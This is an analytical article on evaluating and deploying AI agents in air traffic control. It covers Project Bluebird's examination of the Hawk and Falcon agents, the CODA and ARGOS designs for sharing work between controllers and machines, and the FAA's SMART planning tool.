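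Falcon works out complete plans, representing each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of waypoints and flight levels. It tries many variations and concentrates its search around the best ones. When a new aircraft enters, Falcon looks for the most efficient path, identifies the aircraft in the way, then any aircraft in the way of those, and optimises the whole group together.

### Whether examiners agree

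An exam that relies on judgement is useful only if different examiners would reach similar judgements. To check this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven college instructors independently score each of 19 half-hour runs, some by agents and some by human trainees.

The researchers compared the scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two instructors put the runs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The mean was 0.59. They also calculated Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, and obtained 0.64. These are nearly the same finding, because when m instructors rank the same runs without ties,

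mean correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean correlation of 0.58 between their rankings. If the rankings were unrelated, W would be about 0.14, not 0.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.59 means that two instructors who watched the same two runs would agree on which was better about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they guessed. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times, agreement was clearly lower.

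This is enough to tell a poor agent from a good one, but a close result could depend on which instructor scored it. If three instructors scored each run and the college averaged their scores, the averages from two such panels would be expected to correlate at about 0.81. The check covered instructors' scores for individual runs, but the assessor's final verdict decides whether an agent passes. Nobody has published how often two assessors would reach the same verdict.

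Instructors assessed agents as consistently as they assessed trainees. This is reassuring because agents may control traffic in unfamiliar ways, but the instructors could be consistent and still all share a bias.

### The grades of 2025

The assessors' ratings were as follows.

| Agent and exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
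| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | **Safety** |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its controlling looked less like what the college teaches, since it tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

Richard Cannon of NATS said in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation industry's association, CANSO, that the team had also limited how far ahead one agent could plan in the January exam so that the agent could keep up in real time. This was probably Falcon, since Hawk doesn't plan ahead. Cannon attributed the agent's failure to a lack of processing power, considered its design sound and said that passing hadn't been the aim.

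Hawk's developers used the examiners' comments to improve it. In January the assessor had noted three aircraft that missed their exit levels, one by so much that it affected two other sectors. In August every aircraft reached its exit level. The developers had also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, which the assessor credited in the planning grade. The improvement in coordination is more certain than the improvement in planning, because missed exit levels can be counted, while grading planning depends more on opinion.

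Some of the improvement may be specific to the exercises used in the test. Carvell and colleagues describe only three, so Hawk was probably tested on the same ones in August, after its developers had received detailed feedback on them. Correcting the faults that examiners found in Hawk's performance on those exercises would tend to raise its grades on them more than on new ones. A third round with new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over.

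### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

The assessors rated neither agent satisfactory for safety, but their comments record no loss of separation by either. For Hawk, they list one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. A controller can fail to ensure separation even when the aircraft stay apart. The principle, which NATS teaches its trainees, requires that the instructions pilots already have be enough to keep aircraft separated, even if the weather changes or a crew responds slowly.

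Carvell and colleagues illustrate the idea with two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666. The figures that follow are invented. AEU666 is cruising at level 300. BAW123 is at level 240, and its pilot wants to climb to 340. Their tracks cross at right angles, both are flying at 450 knots, and both will reach the crossing point in six minutes. They will come within 5 nautical miles of each other after about five and a half minutes.

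The agent could clear BAW123 straight to flight level 340, expecting it to climb at 1,500 feet a minute and be well above AEU666 by the time they come within 5 miles of each other. Or it could clear BAW123 to flight level 290 first, and to 340 once the aircraft have passed each other. The table shows BAW123's position relative to AEU666 when they come within 5 miles.

| BAW123's actual climb rate | Cleared straight to 340 | Cleared to 290 first |
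|---|---|---|
| 1,500 feet a minute | About 2,300 feet above | 1,000 feet below |
| 1,200 feet a minute | About 600 feet above: **loss of separation** | 1,000 feet below |
| 1,000 feet a minute | About 500 feet below and still climbing: **on course to collide** | 1,000 feet below |

An agent that monitored the climb would probably notice that it was slow and stop BAW123 at 290 in time. In most runs nothing would go wrong, so counting losses of separation would show no difference between the plans. But the direct climb relies on that second instruction for safety, and the radio channel could be blocked or the crew could miss the call. The stepped climb is safe without a second instruction, though it keeps BAW123 at 290 for about three minutes if the aircraft climbs at the expected rate.

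A turn can avoid that drawback. If AEU666 turns 15 degrees to pass behind BAW123, the two aircraft will stay at least about 8 nautical miles apart, and BAW123 can climb straight to 340 at any vertical rate. The controller then has to check that the new heading keeps AEU666 clear of all other aircraft, and remember to put it back on its route.

Errors of 500 feet a minute are realistic. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The industry's standard model was wrong by an average of about 1,000 feet a minute, and their own model was wrong by about 570. Descents are the hardest phase of flight to predict, so errors in climbs should be smaller.

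The example also suggests why an optimiser like Falcon might struggle with safety. A plan can be free of conflicts from entry to exit and still rely on a turn that the agent won't order for another four minutes. More processing power wouldn't fix this unless the developers also changed what the optimiser searches for.

A short exam is also more informative when it grades whether an agent ensures separation. An agent that completes 90 minutes without a loss of separation could still plausibly have a true rate as high as two losses an hour, which would be disastrous in service. Failures to ensure separation are much more frequent (Hawk had six in three half-hour runs, or four an hour), so even a short exam can detect them.

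### Mallard and the planned live trial

Instructors have to spot these failures by eye, but a computer could look for them by simulating what happens if the agent stops giving instructions. Mallard, a newer agent, checks its own plans in a similar way. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* explains that Mallard is designed to simulate up to an hour ahead with different winds and slow pilot responses, including a case in which communication fails for 15 minutes and aircraft continue on their last instructions. If Mallard finds a conflict, it tries standard solutions in a fixed order, simulates the whole sector again after each one, and backtracks if it can't resolve a new conflict that the solution causes. If it finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller.

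But Mallard's task is simpler than Hawk's. It works in airspace where aircraft use satellite navigation to follow fixed lanes, so it mainly has to choose lanes, levels and speeds. If storms forced aircraft off those lanes, controllers or another tool would have to take over. As of January 2026, its developers had tried it on only a few of the simpler exercises and had yet to give it the full exam.

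When Mallard takes the exam, its grades may overstate its ability, because it checks its plans in the same digital twin that runs the exam. Its predictions would be more accurate there than with real aircraft. Examiners could reduce this advantage by giving the aircraft in the exam climb rates and delays that Mallard's simulations don't use.

Pepper and colleagues count five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning, but the two exam rounds tested only Hawk and Falcon. Outside researchers can't repeat the exam because the college's exercises are confidential. They can now use an open-source version of the twin, and Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* announces a public competition for agents. The competition's results will be comparable with Hawk's grades only if instructors judge the entries by the same method.

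The partners also planned to try an agent on live traffic data in 2026, according to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*. The agent would receive the information available to controllers at the London control centre and instruct simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would then compare its performance with the controllers'. Data would flow in one direction, so the agent could not affect real flights. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, reports two awards for the project but no results from such a trial.

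A live trial would expose the agent to real traffic rather than designed exercises. Comparing the agent with controllers will be difficult, though, because once it turns an aircraft that a controller left alone, the two are handling different situations.

### What a pass would not show

The exam doesn't test whether a controller can work with the agent, because nobody works with it during the exam and the instructor only watches and grades. An agent that passed in all four competencies might still be impossible for a controller to work with.

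Leaving out communication also makes the agent's task easier. The agent can send several text commands at once, while a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. If each instruction and readback takes ten seconds, the last of four instructions starts half a minute late, by which time BAW123 and AEU666 would have closed by more than 5 nautical miles. If a controller had to read out the agent's advisories by radio, the instructions in a plan that was safe in the exam could reach the crews too late. The twin also updates the flight strips automatically, and the researchers can switch off the wind. They leave radio failures and aircraft that stray into the sector for later work.

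A more basic problem with giving software an exam written for people is that a good grade doesn't support the same assumptions about software. When a trainee plans well in three exercises, the college can reasonably assume other abilities that it hasn't tested, such as explaining the plan to a colleague who takes over. Hawk earned a satisfactory grade in planning because it behaved as examiners expect someone who plans to behave, but it had no plan beyond its next instruction. A controller taking over from Hawk would therefore have no plan to continue.

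Carvell and colleagues consider adapting the human factors competency to machines critical to their future work. The digital twin already lets controllers take over individual aircraft, so a licensed controller could take over the whole sector halfway through a run, without warning, and an instructor could grade the next ten minutes. Examiners could also insert errors, as in the experiments with unreliable aids, to measure overreliance.

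So far, controllers have mostly watched the agents and commented. In think-aloud sessions with two agents, Hawk and Falcon, held by Procter and colleagues, controllers found Hawk easier to follow. They appreciated that Falcon showed its plans for every aircraft, but found this a lot to interpret. They also criticised how the agents controlled traffic. This is compatible with Hawk's satisfactory grade in August, because the college grades trainees five months into their training, and licensed controllers expect more of a colleague.

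### How controllers come to trust colleagues and tools

For human controllers, passing exams is only the first step in earning trust. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) and *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) use ethnography, the close observation of people in their normal surroundings, to examine how that trust develops. Procter and Rouncefield watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators. For the earlier paper, they also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with college instructors. Both papers belong to Project Bluebird and seem to draw on the same continuing fieldwork, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

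British controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts. They leave more unsaid with colleagues whose style they know well and use shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster, but they make their intentions explicit and control more cautiously with someone unfamiliar or newly qualified. They have a minimum level of trust even in a stranger because they trust the institution, and the stranger has passed NATS's training and qualified for the sector. Controllers also keep track of how busy their colleagues are and adapt.

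Their trust in tools is similarly conditional. One controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed were not conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another considered a tool right about 90 per cent of the time and had learned where to be careful after being misled by it. Controllers compare one tool with another, exchange tips within the watch, and learn in training never to rely on tools alone. Procter and Rouncefield use the term "trust contours" for the boundaries between situations where a tool deserves more trust and those where it deserves less. They conclude that an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, provided controllers can recognise when to doubt it.

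The conclusion is convincing for tools that are wrong often and in recognisable situations. It is less convincing for an agent that makes a serious error once a year, because hardly anyone on the watch will have experienced one. Retraining an agent could also change its weaknesses, which would make the watch's shared knowledge of them out of date. The study relies on what controllers did and said while their tools were mostly working, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

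If controllers treated an agent as they treat people, passing a much fuller exam might earn it the cautious trust they give a newly qualified stranger. Any further trust would have to come from months of working together. Some of the behaviour that builds trust between colleagues would be hard to reproduce. For example, an agent won't ease off when the controller next to it is overloaded unless its developers have given it a way to detect the overload.

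Procter and Rouncefield advise air navigation providers introducing agents to choose suitable uses, teach controllers an agent's strengths and limits, and monitor it continuously in service. They advise developers to design displays that help controllers judge, as they work, how far to trust the agent. The earlier paper adds that controllers need to be able to connect an agent's behaviour with the circumstances that produced it, and that informal exchanges within a watch matter as much as formal training. A provider could support these exchanges by circulating short accounts of the agent's mistakes and the traffic situation in which each occurred.

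The 2026 paper considers two ways of using an agent. The agent could recommend actions for the controller to accept or reject, or it could control the sector while the controller supervises. The risk of skill fade is greater in the second case, so Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and keeping controllers in hands-on practice.

An existing rule could limit how much controllers supervise agents instead of controlling traffic themselves. British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. If supervising an agent counted towards those hours, a controller could stay qualified with almost no practice at controlling traffic. If it didn't, a sector with 20 qualified controllers would need 280 hours of human control a month. That is almost 40 per cent of the hours in a sector that is open around the clock with one controller in charge at a time. Some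 of those hours would have to be busy for the practice to be worth much.

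## Dividing tasks and flights between controller and machine

The agents in Project Bluebird's exam control every aircraft in a sector. A machine could instead share the work with a controller, and two European projects divide it in different ways. CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant), a SESAR project, designed an assistant that takes over routine tasks when the controller is busy. Eurocontrol is developing ARGOS, a prototype for its control centre in Maastricht, which could handle some flights completely while the controller handles the others. In both designs, the machine will sometimes have to hand work back to the controller, possibly at a bad moment.

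### When CODA offers help

CODA ran from September 2023 to February 2026, with NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, among its partners. The project focused on when to transfer work, not on the AI that would do it. CODA's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) assumes that reliable AI assistants will exist and that the rules will allow real-time measurement of controllers' mental states.

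Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant with three modes.

| Mode | Who starts a transfer | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The controller | Nothing moves |
| Proactive-Light | The assistant proposes it and waits for approval | The controller keeps the task |
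| Proactive-Strong | The assistant, which notifies the controller | The assistant takes the task |

An assistant that acted only on request would never surprise anyone, but a busy controller would have to stop and ask for help. CODA's assistant therefore also changes mode by itself, depending on the traffic, the routine tasks waiting and the controller's mental state. Sensors estimate the mental state from signals such as brain activity and heart rate. The assistant rates each of the three as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future, and combines the two ratings:

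score = w × current rating + (1 − w) × predicted rating

The weight w sets how much the present counts, and the highest of the three scores determines the mode. For example, with w at 0.5, traffic that is medium now but will soon be high scores 2.5. If routine tasks score 2 and mental strain scores 1, the overall score is 2.5. With an invented threshold of 2.25, the assistant would start proposing transfers before the traffic arrived. An average of the three scores would be only 1.8, which is below the threshold despite the coming peak.

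To avoid switching rapidly back and forth between modes, the system changes mode only after the score has stayed past a threshold for a set time, and it uses a lower threshold for reducing help than for increasing it. Proactive-Strong also requires enough confidence in the mental-state estimate.

Six ratings with three possible values each give 729 combinations, far too many for controllers to learn, so the researchers also built a decision tree. It reaches an action after at most four questions, which makes it easy to give a reason such as "high predicted traffic". The researchers asked project partners, students and controllers what the assistant should do in sample situations, and collected 215 answers. These could cover at most 29 per cent of the combinations, so they are more useful for finding disagreements than for confirming the rules.

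### Which tasks the assistant may take

The assistant may take only tasks that have no direct effect on separation and that the controller can see, interrupt and reverse. It might prepare a transponder code change (the code identifies an aircraft on radar) or a handover to the next sector, or suggest a standard arrival route. The controller keeps conflict detection, conflict resolution, holding and emergencies, as well as any flight in a suspected conflict.

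The purpose of an instruction can matter more than its type. The assistant may suggest slowing an aircraft to smooth the flow of traffic, but not to keep it apart from another. This boundary is sensible, but the assistant might not be able to identify the purpose. Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep different landing orders possible. The assistant could treat the delayed instruction as an overdue task. They expect the controller to reject the transfer in such cases, so the controller has to check the assistant's judgement just when it is supposed to be saving effort.

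### The veto and the ownership display

In Proactive-Strong mode, the first design gave the controller five seconds to veto a transfer. An instruction and readback can take ten seconds, so a controller talking to a crew could miss the whole window. Controllers who reviewed the prototype called five seconds "much too short", preferred ten and thought 15 even better. They also wanted to take a task back at any time until the assistant had started on it. The revised design allows this up to a "commit point". After that, the controller has to correct the result by normal procedures, for instance by calling the next sector about a handover that has already been sent.

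The display has one column for the controller and one for the assistant. Each flight has a card that moves to the other column when a task changes owner, and a proposed transfer sits between the columns until somebody decides. A timeline shows upcoming tasks, with lines marking decision deadlines. A small triangle shows how strongly traffic, tasks and mental state each affect the current mode. When a transfer occurs, the display shows a short reason and the available responses.

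An earlier version had a third column for unassigned tasks, which controllers found unhelpful. They also wanted ownership marked on the radar screen, with a symbol beside anything the assistant had changed. The prototype used a separate screen instead, which the researchers describe as a compromise. A separate screen gives controllers an extra monitoring task, because they have to look away from the traffic to see who is handling it.

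### What controllers asked for

The researchers held three workshops at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Four experienced en-route controllers and three students attended the first, in November 2023. Two experienced controllers and two engineering students attended the second, in July 2024, and two experienced controllers attended the third, in October 2024. All eight experienced controllers were instructors with more than 15 years in the job.

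The controllers valued help with routine work but wanted to know what each task label meant and what the assistant was about to do. Whether a task was critical depended on the situation. Holding, for example, becomes more critical as the number of aircraft grows. They wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, because these affect their plans, and found three minutes uncomfortable. They wanted brief explanations, with more detail on request, and thought a simple fatigue warning would tell them enough about their own mental state. They suggested also alerting the supervisor if a controller was overloaded. They wanted training, evidence that the assistant saves time in heavy traffic, and moderate use so that they would keep their skills.

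The veto and preview times come from the final workshop, so they rest on the opinions of two people looking at a prototype. They are reasonable values to start testing with. The workshops didn't measure how quickly controllers notice a transfer or how often they misunderstand one.

### CODA's simulation

*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes a simulation in Madrid in March 2025 in which four controllers used a CODA prototype. Pseudo-pilots answered them by radio, and the traffic either grew steadily, declined or had two sharp peaks. For technical reasons, the prototype transferred whole flights instead of individual tasks, so the trial tested something closer to ARGOS than to the assistant in the workshops. In one mode the controllers approved each transfer, and in another the system assigned flights itself and the controllers could take them back. The screen marked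 the AI's flights with yellow circles.

Mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the fact that controllers needed time to learn the system and had to monitor the AI's flights. Vigilance and situation awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and fewer conflicts occurred during traffic peaks. The predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonably accurate, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time.

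The results are encouraging for such an early design, but four controllers are too few to show whether workload really stayed the same. The project's accounts also differ, since CODA's July 2025 summary lists workload among the improvements. According to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025), the simulator's displays differed from those real controllers use, and it could run scenarios only for a limited time. Predicting what controllers will have to do next is also difficult. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* reports that the project's first model for this had too little data to be accurate, and that the researchers developed another.

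### ARGOS and flights with a single owner

Eurocontrol's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that would show controllers conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that ARGOS was the closest any system had come to automating decisions in air traffic control, but that it was not yet in operation. ARGOS uses heuristics, or practical rules, instead of state-of-the-art AI.

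One reason to divide flights rather than tasks is that a machine that does part of every task gives the controller a lot to check. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) compares such a machine to a trainee under close supervision, since the controller may spend as long analysing its solution as finding one. If each flight is assigned to either the controller or the machine, the two can work in parallel. Current law is an obstacle because it makes the controller ultimately responsible for decisions about every flight.

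Maastricht's developers distinguish between "basic" and "non-basic" flights. *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* (Hendrickx, 2023 slides) summarizes the approach as leaving routine work to the machine so that controllers can focus on the challenging work. A flight may be basic when it enters the sector and stop being basic a few minutes later, so the selection of basic flights has to allow for what other aircraft will do.

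De Rooij tested ways to select flights with Maastricht controllers, using research software rather than ARGOS itself. In an exploratory simulation, also described in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six controllers could delegate any flights they liked. They came to accept the idea with practice, but almost all ignored the suggested allocation. Most also rejected a geographic split, in which the machine handles all traffic in one area and the controller handles the traffic in another.

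In a later experiment, controllers rated how complex a single flight would be to handle in a snapshot of real traffic. Individual ratings differed, but they reliably identified the simplest and the most complex flights, so one scheme for selecting flights could probably work for all controllers. Complexity depended mainly on how a flight might interact with others. The final simulation compared two ways of selecting flights, by interactions and by traffic flow. Controllers preferred selection by interactions, which was also slightly more efficient.

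### When the machine's flight meets the controller's

Simple arithmetic suggests why interactions matter so much. If a sector contains n flights and the machine handles k of them, the number of pairs with one flight from each side is

mixed pairs = k × (n − k)

If the machine handles seven of 15 flights and the controller handles the other eight, 56 of the 105 possible pairs include one flight from each. If the machine's flights were chosen at random, more than half of all conflicts would be between a machine's flight and a controller's. Giving the machine flights that are unlikely to come near others reduces this share, although traffic can change after the flights are assigned.

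A conflict between a flight handled by the controller and one handled by the machine needs a clear rule about who acts. If the two aircraft are converging at level 340, the controller and the machine might each climb their own aircraft to 350, leaving them still in conflict. If each waits for the other to act, the conflict goes unresolved.

The controller could resolve every mixed conflict, taking over the machine's flight if necessary. This keeps a person in charge but adds work when traffic is already difficult. Alternatively, the machine could always move its own flight, so the controller could plan on it giving way. That would be simpler for the controller but only works if the machine can find a safe move. De Rooij concluded that, to reduce mixed conflicts, the machine should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and take account of the standing agreements with neighbouring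 sectors. Otherwise it may send a flight towards an exit level that a controller would have known to avoid.

### Three flights return before a storm

A storm can make several basic flights complex at once. In this invented example, the controller has seven flights and the machine has eight. A storm is growing across the routes of three of the machine's flights, and the machine isn't allowed to plan detours around storms. The three crews need new headings within three, four and five minutes.

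The machine alerts the controller and lists the three flights in order of urgency. It keeps responsibility for each flight until the controller accepts it, so no flight is ever without an owner. For each one, the controller needs to learn:

- its position, level, speed and heading, and the last clearance its crew accepted;
- any instruction the machine has sent that the crew has not answered;
- what the machine planned to do next, and which conflicts it was avoiding;
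- the exit conditions agreed with the next sector;
- what the crew have requested, including which side of the storm they want to pass.

An unanswered instruction is especially dangerous during a transfer from machine to controller. If the machine has just sent a climb instruction by data link, the crew may accept it after the controller has planned around the old level. The machine should cancel the instruction or point it out to the controller before the transfer. The controller should then use the radio for anything urgent, since data link is too slow.

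The controller then chooses a detour, checks it against all the other traffic, agrees a new exit with the next sector and instructs the crew. The machine has to keep its five remaining flights away from the new paths, so it needs to receive the detours as soon as the controller chooses them.

Suppose the controller takes 10 seconds to notice the alert and then, for each flight, 25 seconds to understand its situation, 25 to check a detour, 40 to agree the exit and 10 to instruct the crew. Scanning the seven original flights takes another 10 seconds of every minute. The table shows the time to spare when each crew receives its new heading.

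| Arrangement | First flight | Second flight | Third flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller works alone | 48 seconds | **12 seconds late** | **72 seconds late** |
| Planner agrees the exits at the same time | 96 seconds | 84 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Controller works alone but has two minutes' more notice | 168 seconds | 108 seconds | 48 seconds |

A second person, the planner, would help here as much as better software, but only if they aren't already busy with the same storm, and they probably will be. Earlier notice would help too, but storm forecasts are uncertain, so a machine that returned flights to the controller two minutes earlier would also return some that turned out not to need a detour.

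Real controllers may be faster or slower than this. Bonelli reports no measured handback time, and the five or six minutes that controllers requested in Toulouse were for mode changes in routine tasks. Until somebody measures handback time, designers can't know how much notice the machine should give.

The design also needs a fallback in case the controller doesn't respond. Moving conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels, as Mallard would, keeps them apart but doesn't route them around the storm. The crews would have to request a detour themselves, which adds radio calls, or turn without clearance.

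### Does adaptation steady the workload?

CODA's aim is to predict a peak in workload and reduce it by transferring work in advance. The idea is attractive because routine tasks tend to pile up when the traffic is heaviest. But every transfer also costs attention. If s is the time the controller would have spent on a task, d the time to consider the transfer, m the time to monitor the result, p the chance of taking the task back and c the extra work when that happens, the average saving is

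saving = (1 − p) × s − d − m − p × c

Suppose a task takes a controller 20 seconds. Delegating it takes 4 seconds to consider the transfer and 6 to monitor it, and if the controller takes the task back, that adds 15 seconds of work on top of the task itself. If that happens one time in ten, each transfer saves an average of 6.5 seconds. If it happens four times in ten, each transfer adds an average of 4 seconds. The tasks that CODA classifies as safe to delegate are mostly short, so delegating them can save little time.

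Designers could reduce the effort of deciding what to delegate by grouping similar tasks, and the display lets the controller delegate them together. They could also reduce monitoring, but only once the assistant had proved reliable. CODA's simulation doesn't show whether these changes would save enough effort, though Bonelli's explanation for the unchanged workload suggests that monitoring offset at least some of the savings.

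Giving the machine whole flights could save the controller more time than giving it single tasks, but could also cause a larger jump in workload when the flights are handed back. Flights normally enter a sector one by one, and the controller hears each crew call in. After a handback, the controller receives several flights at once, partway through plans the controller did not make. The jump would be larger still if managers had used the lighter workload to let more traffic into the sector. A simulation in which the machine never hands anything back would miss this jump.

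Sensors add another source of error. Veyrié and colleagues warn that many things besides mental state affect physiological signals, that studies disagree about some of these effects, and that other effects appear only after a delay. An assistant that relies on these signals may offer unwanted help to a controller who is tense because of a phone call from home, or fail to help one who is calm because they haven't noticed a conflict.

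CODA handles part of this problem well. Because it uses the highest score, heavy traffic can trigger proposals even if the sensors suggest that the controller is relaxed. The assistant also never takes over a safety-critical task based on a sensor reading. However, the highest-score rule could also let a high strain reading alone trigger proposals in light traffic, although elsewhere the researchers intend strain to count only together with high demand.

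A more serious problem is that controllers could lose help when their workload peaks. Proactive-Strong ends if confidence in the estimate of the controller's mental state falls too low, and movement can spoil a recording of brain activity. A controller who is turning between screens and reaching for the telephone is likely both busy and moving. One of the published rules also ends Proactive-Light when the estimate fails, although the accompanying text allows that mode without sensors.

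The designers defend falling back to manual work as the cautious choice when the evidence is poor. That is true for new transfers, but suddenly returning tasks the assistant already holds to the controller could be worse than letting it finish them. A better fallback would stop new automatic transfers, let the assistant complete what it had started unless the controller objected, and keep Proactive-Light available based on traffic alone.

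The flight-sharing design has a similar weakness that better sensors wouldn't fix. A storm that pushes three of the machine's flights outside its limits, and so back to the controller, will probably disrupt the controller's own seven as well. CODA's researchers hope that future assistants will help with storm detours, which would mean fewer returns, but each assistant will still have limits. Designers can delay handbacks or spread them out, and managers can keep enough spare capacity for the flights likely to return together, though keeping that capacity gives up some of the extra traffic the machine was supposed to allow.

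### Testing ownership and handback

Assessors can measure ownership errors with a freeze test, pausing the simulation just after a transfer to ask the controller who is responsible for each flight or task. If 24 controllers each face three pauses with 15 flights, they give 1,080 answers, enough to detect an error rate of about 1 per cent. Assessors should count two kinds of error separately, because nobody may act on a flight the controller wrongly thinks the machine has, while both may act on one the controller wrongly thinks is their own. Some transfers should take place while the controller is on the radio, because a display that works in a quiet moment may fail then.

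To find out how long controllers need to regain awareness, assessors could pause different runs 30, 60, 120 and 240 seconds after a handback. They would ask the controller about each returned flight's last clearance, its next conflict and what it needs to do next. Controllers who had handled the same flights from the start should answer the same questions to provide a baseline, since even they won't get everything right. The time to regain awareness is the point at which controllers who took flights back do about as well as that baseline. The moment a controller presses a button to accept a flight is a poor substitute, because a controller can accept a flight before understanding its situation.

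Assessors should also report performance in the first five minutes after a handback separately. If a controller who normally makes one error an hour makes errors at four times that rate during those five minutes, the rate over the whole hour rises by only 25 per cent. Assessors should record how much time remained when the controller instructed each returned flight, and whether the controller neglected other flights meanwhile. Some runs should combine the storm with a loss of the mental-state signal, an absent planner or a mixed conflict.

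A centre could detect skill fade by testing controllers without the machine, first before it enters service and then every few months, using both ordinary traffic and sudden handbacks. It should also log what controllers do by hand. If the machine takes all the basic flights, controllers may still handle plenty of difficult ones by day, but new controllers would lose the easy traffic they use to build their routines. At night, controllers may have little left to do. Hendrickx's slides list boredom at the workstation and high-intensity training to maintain competence next to COVID, presumably because traffic was light during the pandemic. A centre that gave its night traffic to a machine would probably need similar training permanently. It could also leave some basic flights with the controllers on duty to keep them in practice.

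## The FAA's SMART tool in Washington airspace

CODA's assistant and ARGOS are still prototypes, but the FAA has used SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on real traffic since 21 September 2026, starting with the airspace around Washington's three main airports. On 10 November the agency announced it was expanding SMART to all 22 American en-route centres. SMART plans traffic and does not separate aircraft, but a bad plan can send a controller more aircraft than one person can handle.

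### What SMART does

Air Space Intelligence, a software company, won the 12-year, $875 million contract in June 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the company is also supplying a larger system called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), which will replace decades-old software at the FAA's national command center. FMDS estimates how many flights are coming and how many the airspace and airports can handle. SMART, part of FMDS, uses the data to propose changes to schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

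SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Staff currently often have to collect such information from many screens and spreadsheets. The FAA says SMART identifies "conflicts", by which it generally means flights competing for the same runway or airspace, not two aircraft about to lose separation. The FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer alongside existing systems and states that controllers remain responsible for separation.

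Officials have described very different planning horizons. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of finding problems up to 45 days ahead and moving individual flights by a few minutes (Quartz, 2026). Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* mentions predictions up to six months ahead, and a first use at 24,000 feet and above. Six weeks before a flight, software can compare airline schedules with normal capacity but can't predict where thunderstorms will be. Two hours before, the storms may matter more than the schedule. Assessors therefore need a separate accuracy figure for SMART at each horizon.

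### From a forecast to a controller's sector

According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), a recommendation passes through three groups of people. Specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the Air Traffic Control System Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. Staff there pass them to the facilities that control the affected airspace, and local managers decide whether to act on them.

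In an invented example, SMART predicts at 14:00 that one sector will be too full at 17:00 and that its neighbour will have room. The specialists recommend rerouting 15 flights an hour through the neighbouring sector, and the local managers agree. The average number of aircraft in a sector at once is

aircraft in the sector = flights entering per hour × hours each flight spends there

The neighbouring sector is already due to receive 60 flights an hour, and each takes 12 minutes to cross it, so it holds 12 aircraft on average. Suppose its controllers can handle 16. A storm that SMART had not predicted then drifts into the sector, and detours lengthen each crossing to 16 minutes.

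| Traffic entering the sector | Fair weather, as predicted | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 flights an hour, without the reroutes | 12 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
| 75 flights an hour, with the reroutes | 15 aircraft | **20 aircraft** |

The plan looked safe because 15 aircraft is below the sector's limit of 16. But the storm pushes the count to 20, when it would have reached only 16 without the plan, and the number of pairs that could come into conflict is 190 instead of 120. More crews are also asking for detours. By then many of the rerouted flights are in the air, so managers can no longer hold them on the ground. Out-of-date staffing data could cause the same problem, for instance if SMART assumed that two teams were working a sector that managers had just given to one.

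The FAA expects SMART to reduce controllers' workload by preventing congestion, and it may well do so. But a bad plan from SMART could increase their workload, so a safety assessment has to cover both effects.

The three reviews give less protection if every group looks at the same wrong forecast. If each group independently stopped half of all faulty recommendations, only one in eight would reach a controller. But if only the local managers have other information, such as a call from a supervisor about the storm, half get through. The controllers who will receive the traffic are not part of the review unless a manager asks them.

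### Early results and a ground stop

In its November announcement, the FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day, in a region where Reagan National Airport alone presumably handles hundreds.

The savings are plausible, but it isn't clear what the FAA compared the flights with. If it compared their actual delays with the delays SMART had predicted, the savings would look too large whenever SMART predicted too much delay. The average also leaves out any delay to other flights and doesn't measure controllers' workload.

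A sample of 180 flights is also too small to show that harmful reroutes are rare. Even if none of those flights had a problem caused by rerouting, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 60, or one harmful reroute every two or three weeks at Washington's pace.

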